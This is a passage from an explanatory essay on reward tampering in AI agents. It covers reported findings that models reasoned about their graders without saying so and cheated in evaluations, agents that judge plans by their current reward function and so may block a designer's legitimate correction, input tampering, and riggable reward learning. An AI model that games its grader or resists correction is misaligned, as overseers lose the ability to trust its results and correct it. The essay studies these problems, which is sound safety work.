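Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 was reasoning about graders without putting this into words. These signs grew during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. They also report that METR, which evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

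These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on the source of the reward signal, at the expense of what the developer wants. They don't show a model running the sheet-of-paper test or trying to take control of its grader. The o3 versions learned about the grader's preferences from documents, and the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose.

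Varying the training environment helped with the coin and the cheese, but it may not correct this. When the proxy is the grader's approval, no training situation can penalise it, because that approval is the reward. Where the grader is wrong, a model that follows the grader gets more reward than one that doesn't.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

One proposed remedy changes how the agent compares plans. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea back to work from 2007. An ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of

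R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The altered agent replaces Θₜ with the function in force when it makes the plan.

In the running example, an agent pushes one diamond and three rocks around a grid. It earns a point for each diamond in the goal area and loses a point for each rock. If it could rewrite its reward function so that rocks also earned a point, then doing so and bringing in everything would score 4 by the new function but 1 − 3 = −2 by the present one. Bringing in only the diamond scores 1. The ordinary agent rewrites its function because it counts the points the new function would give. The altered agent compares plans using its present function, so it leaves the function alone.

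The altered agent may also resist a legitimate correction. If the designer decides that she wants rocks after all, an agent that foresees the change can predict that it will fill the goal area with rocks once it is updated. That outcome is bad by its current reward function, so it has a reason to block the update.

This remedy doesn't solve the box-and-camera problem either. The sheet of paper changes the reward function's input but leaves the function itself unchanged, and the current function gives full reward for a picture of a 1. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, input tampering, which needs its own design principle. One earlier proposal applies the reward function to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knew there was a 0.6 behind the paper would then count 0.6. In his essay, Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' solution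 to input tampering requires a known environment, and that nobody can write an accurate model of the real world by hand.

### Learning processes that the agent cannot steer

An agent that asks people what to value can have a similar incentive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Because banking is easier, a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1 for becoming a doctor.

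| What the child knows beforehand | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 |

In the last case the child asks the mother and learns nothing, since it already knew both answers. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, and it can lead to choices that are bad by every standard under consideration. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 2 points. Asking the father is then better by both standards, with 10 points rather than 8 for a would-be banker and 1 rather than −1 for a would-be doctor. The child still asks the mother, because that gives it 8 points as a banker, while asking the father gives it 1 as a doctor.

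A process is unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change which reward function it learns on average. Asking the parents is unriggable when they answer independently, but that doesn't stop the agent from influencing the result, because its choice of parent still decides the career whenever they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chess program. A coin flip decides whether the program plays white or black, and it normally earns a point if that colour wins. Before the flip, the program can reverse the reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

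Their stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that a fact about the world determines the reward function and the agent's questions can only provide evidence about that fact. The case in which the parents agree meets this condition, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent adopts the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy, such as always asking the father. If the father would have said "doctor", the child's goal is to become a doctor even if it asks the mother. The agent may never ask the father, so it needs a world model good enough to estimate his answer.

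Someone also has to choose the fact that determines the reward. For the box and camera, that fact should be the number on the box, and the designer would have to specify it in a form the agent could use. Cohen's argument starts from how hard that is. Part of the problem is easier when a robot asks people for guidance. The designer can require the robot to ask the householder about dark porches and can write the question in advance. The robot then can't try other people or other wordings to get a more convenient answer, though it might still influence what the householder sees before she answers.
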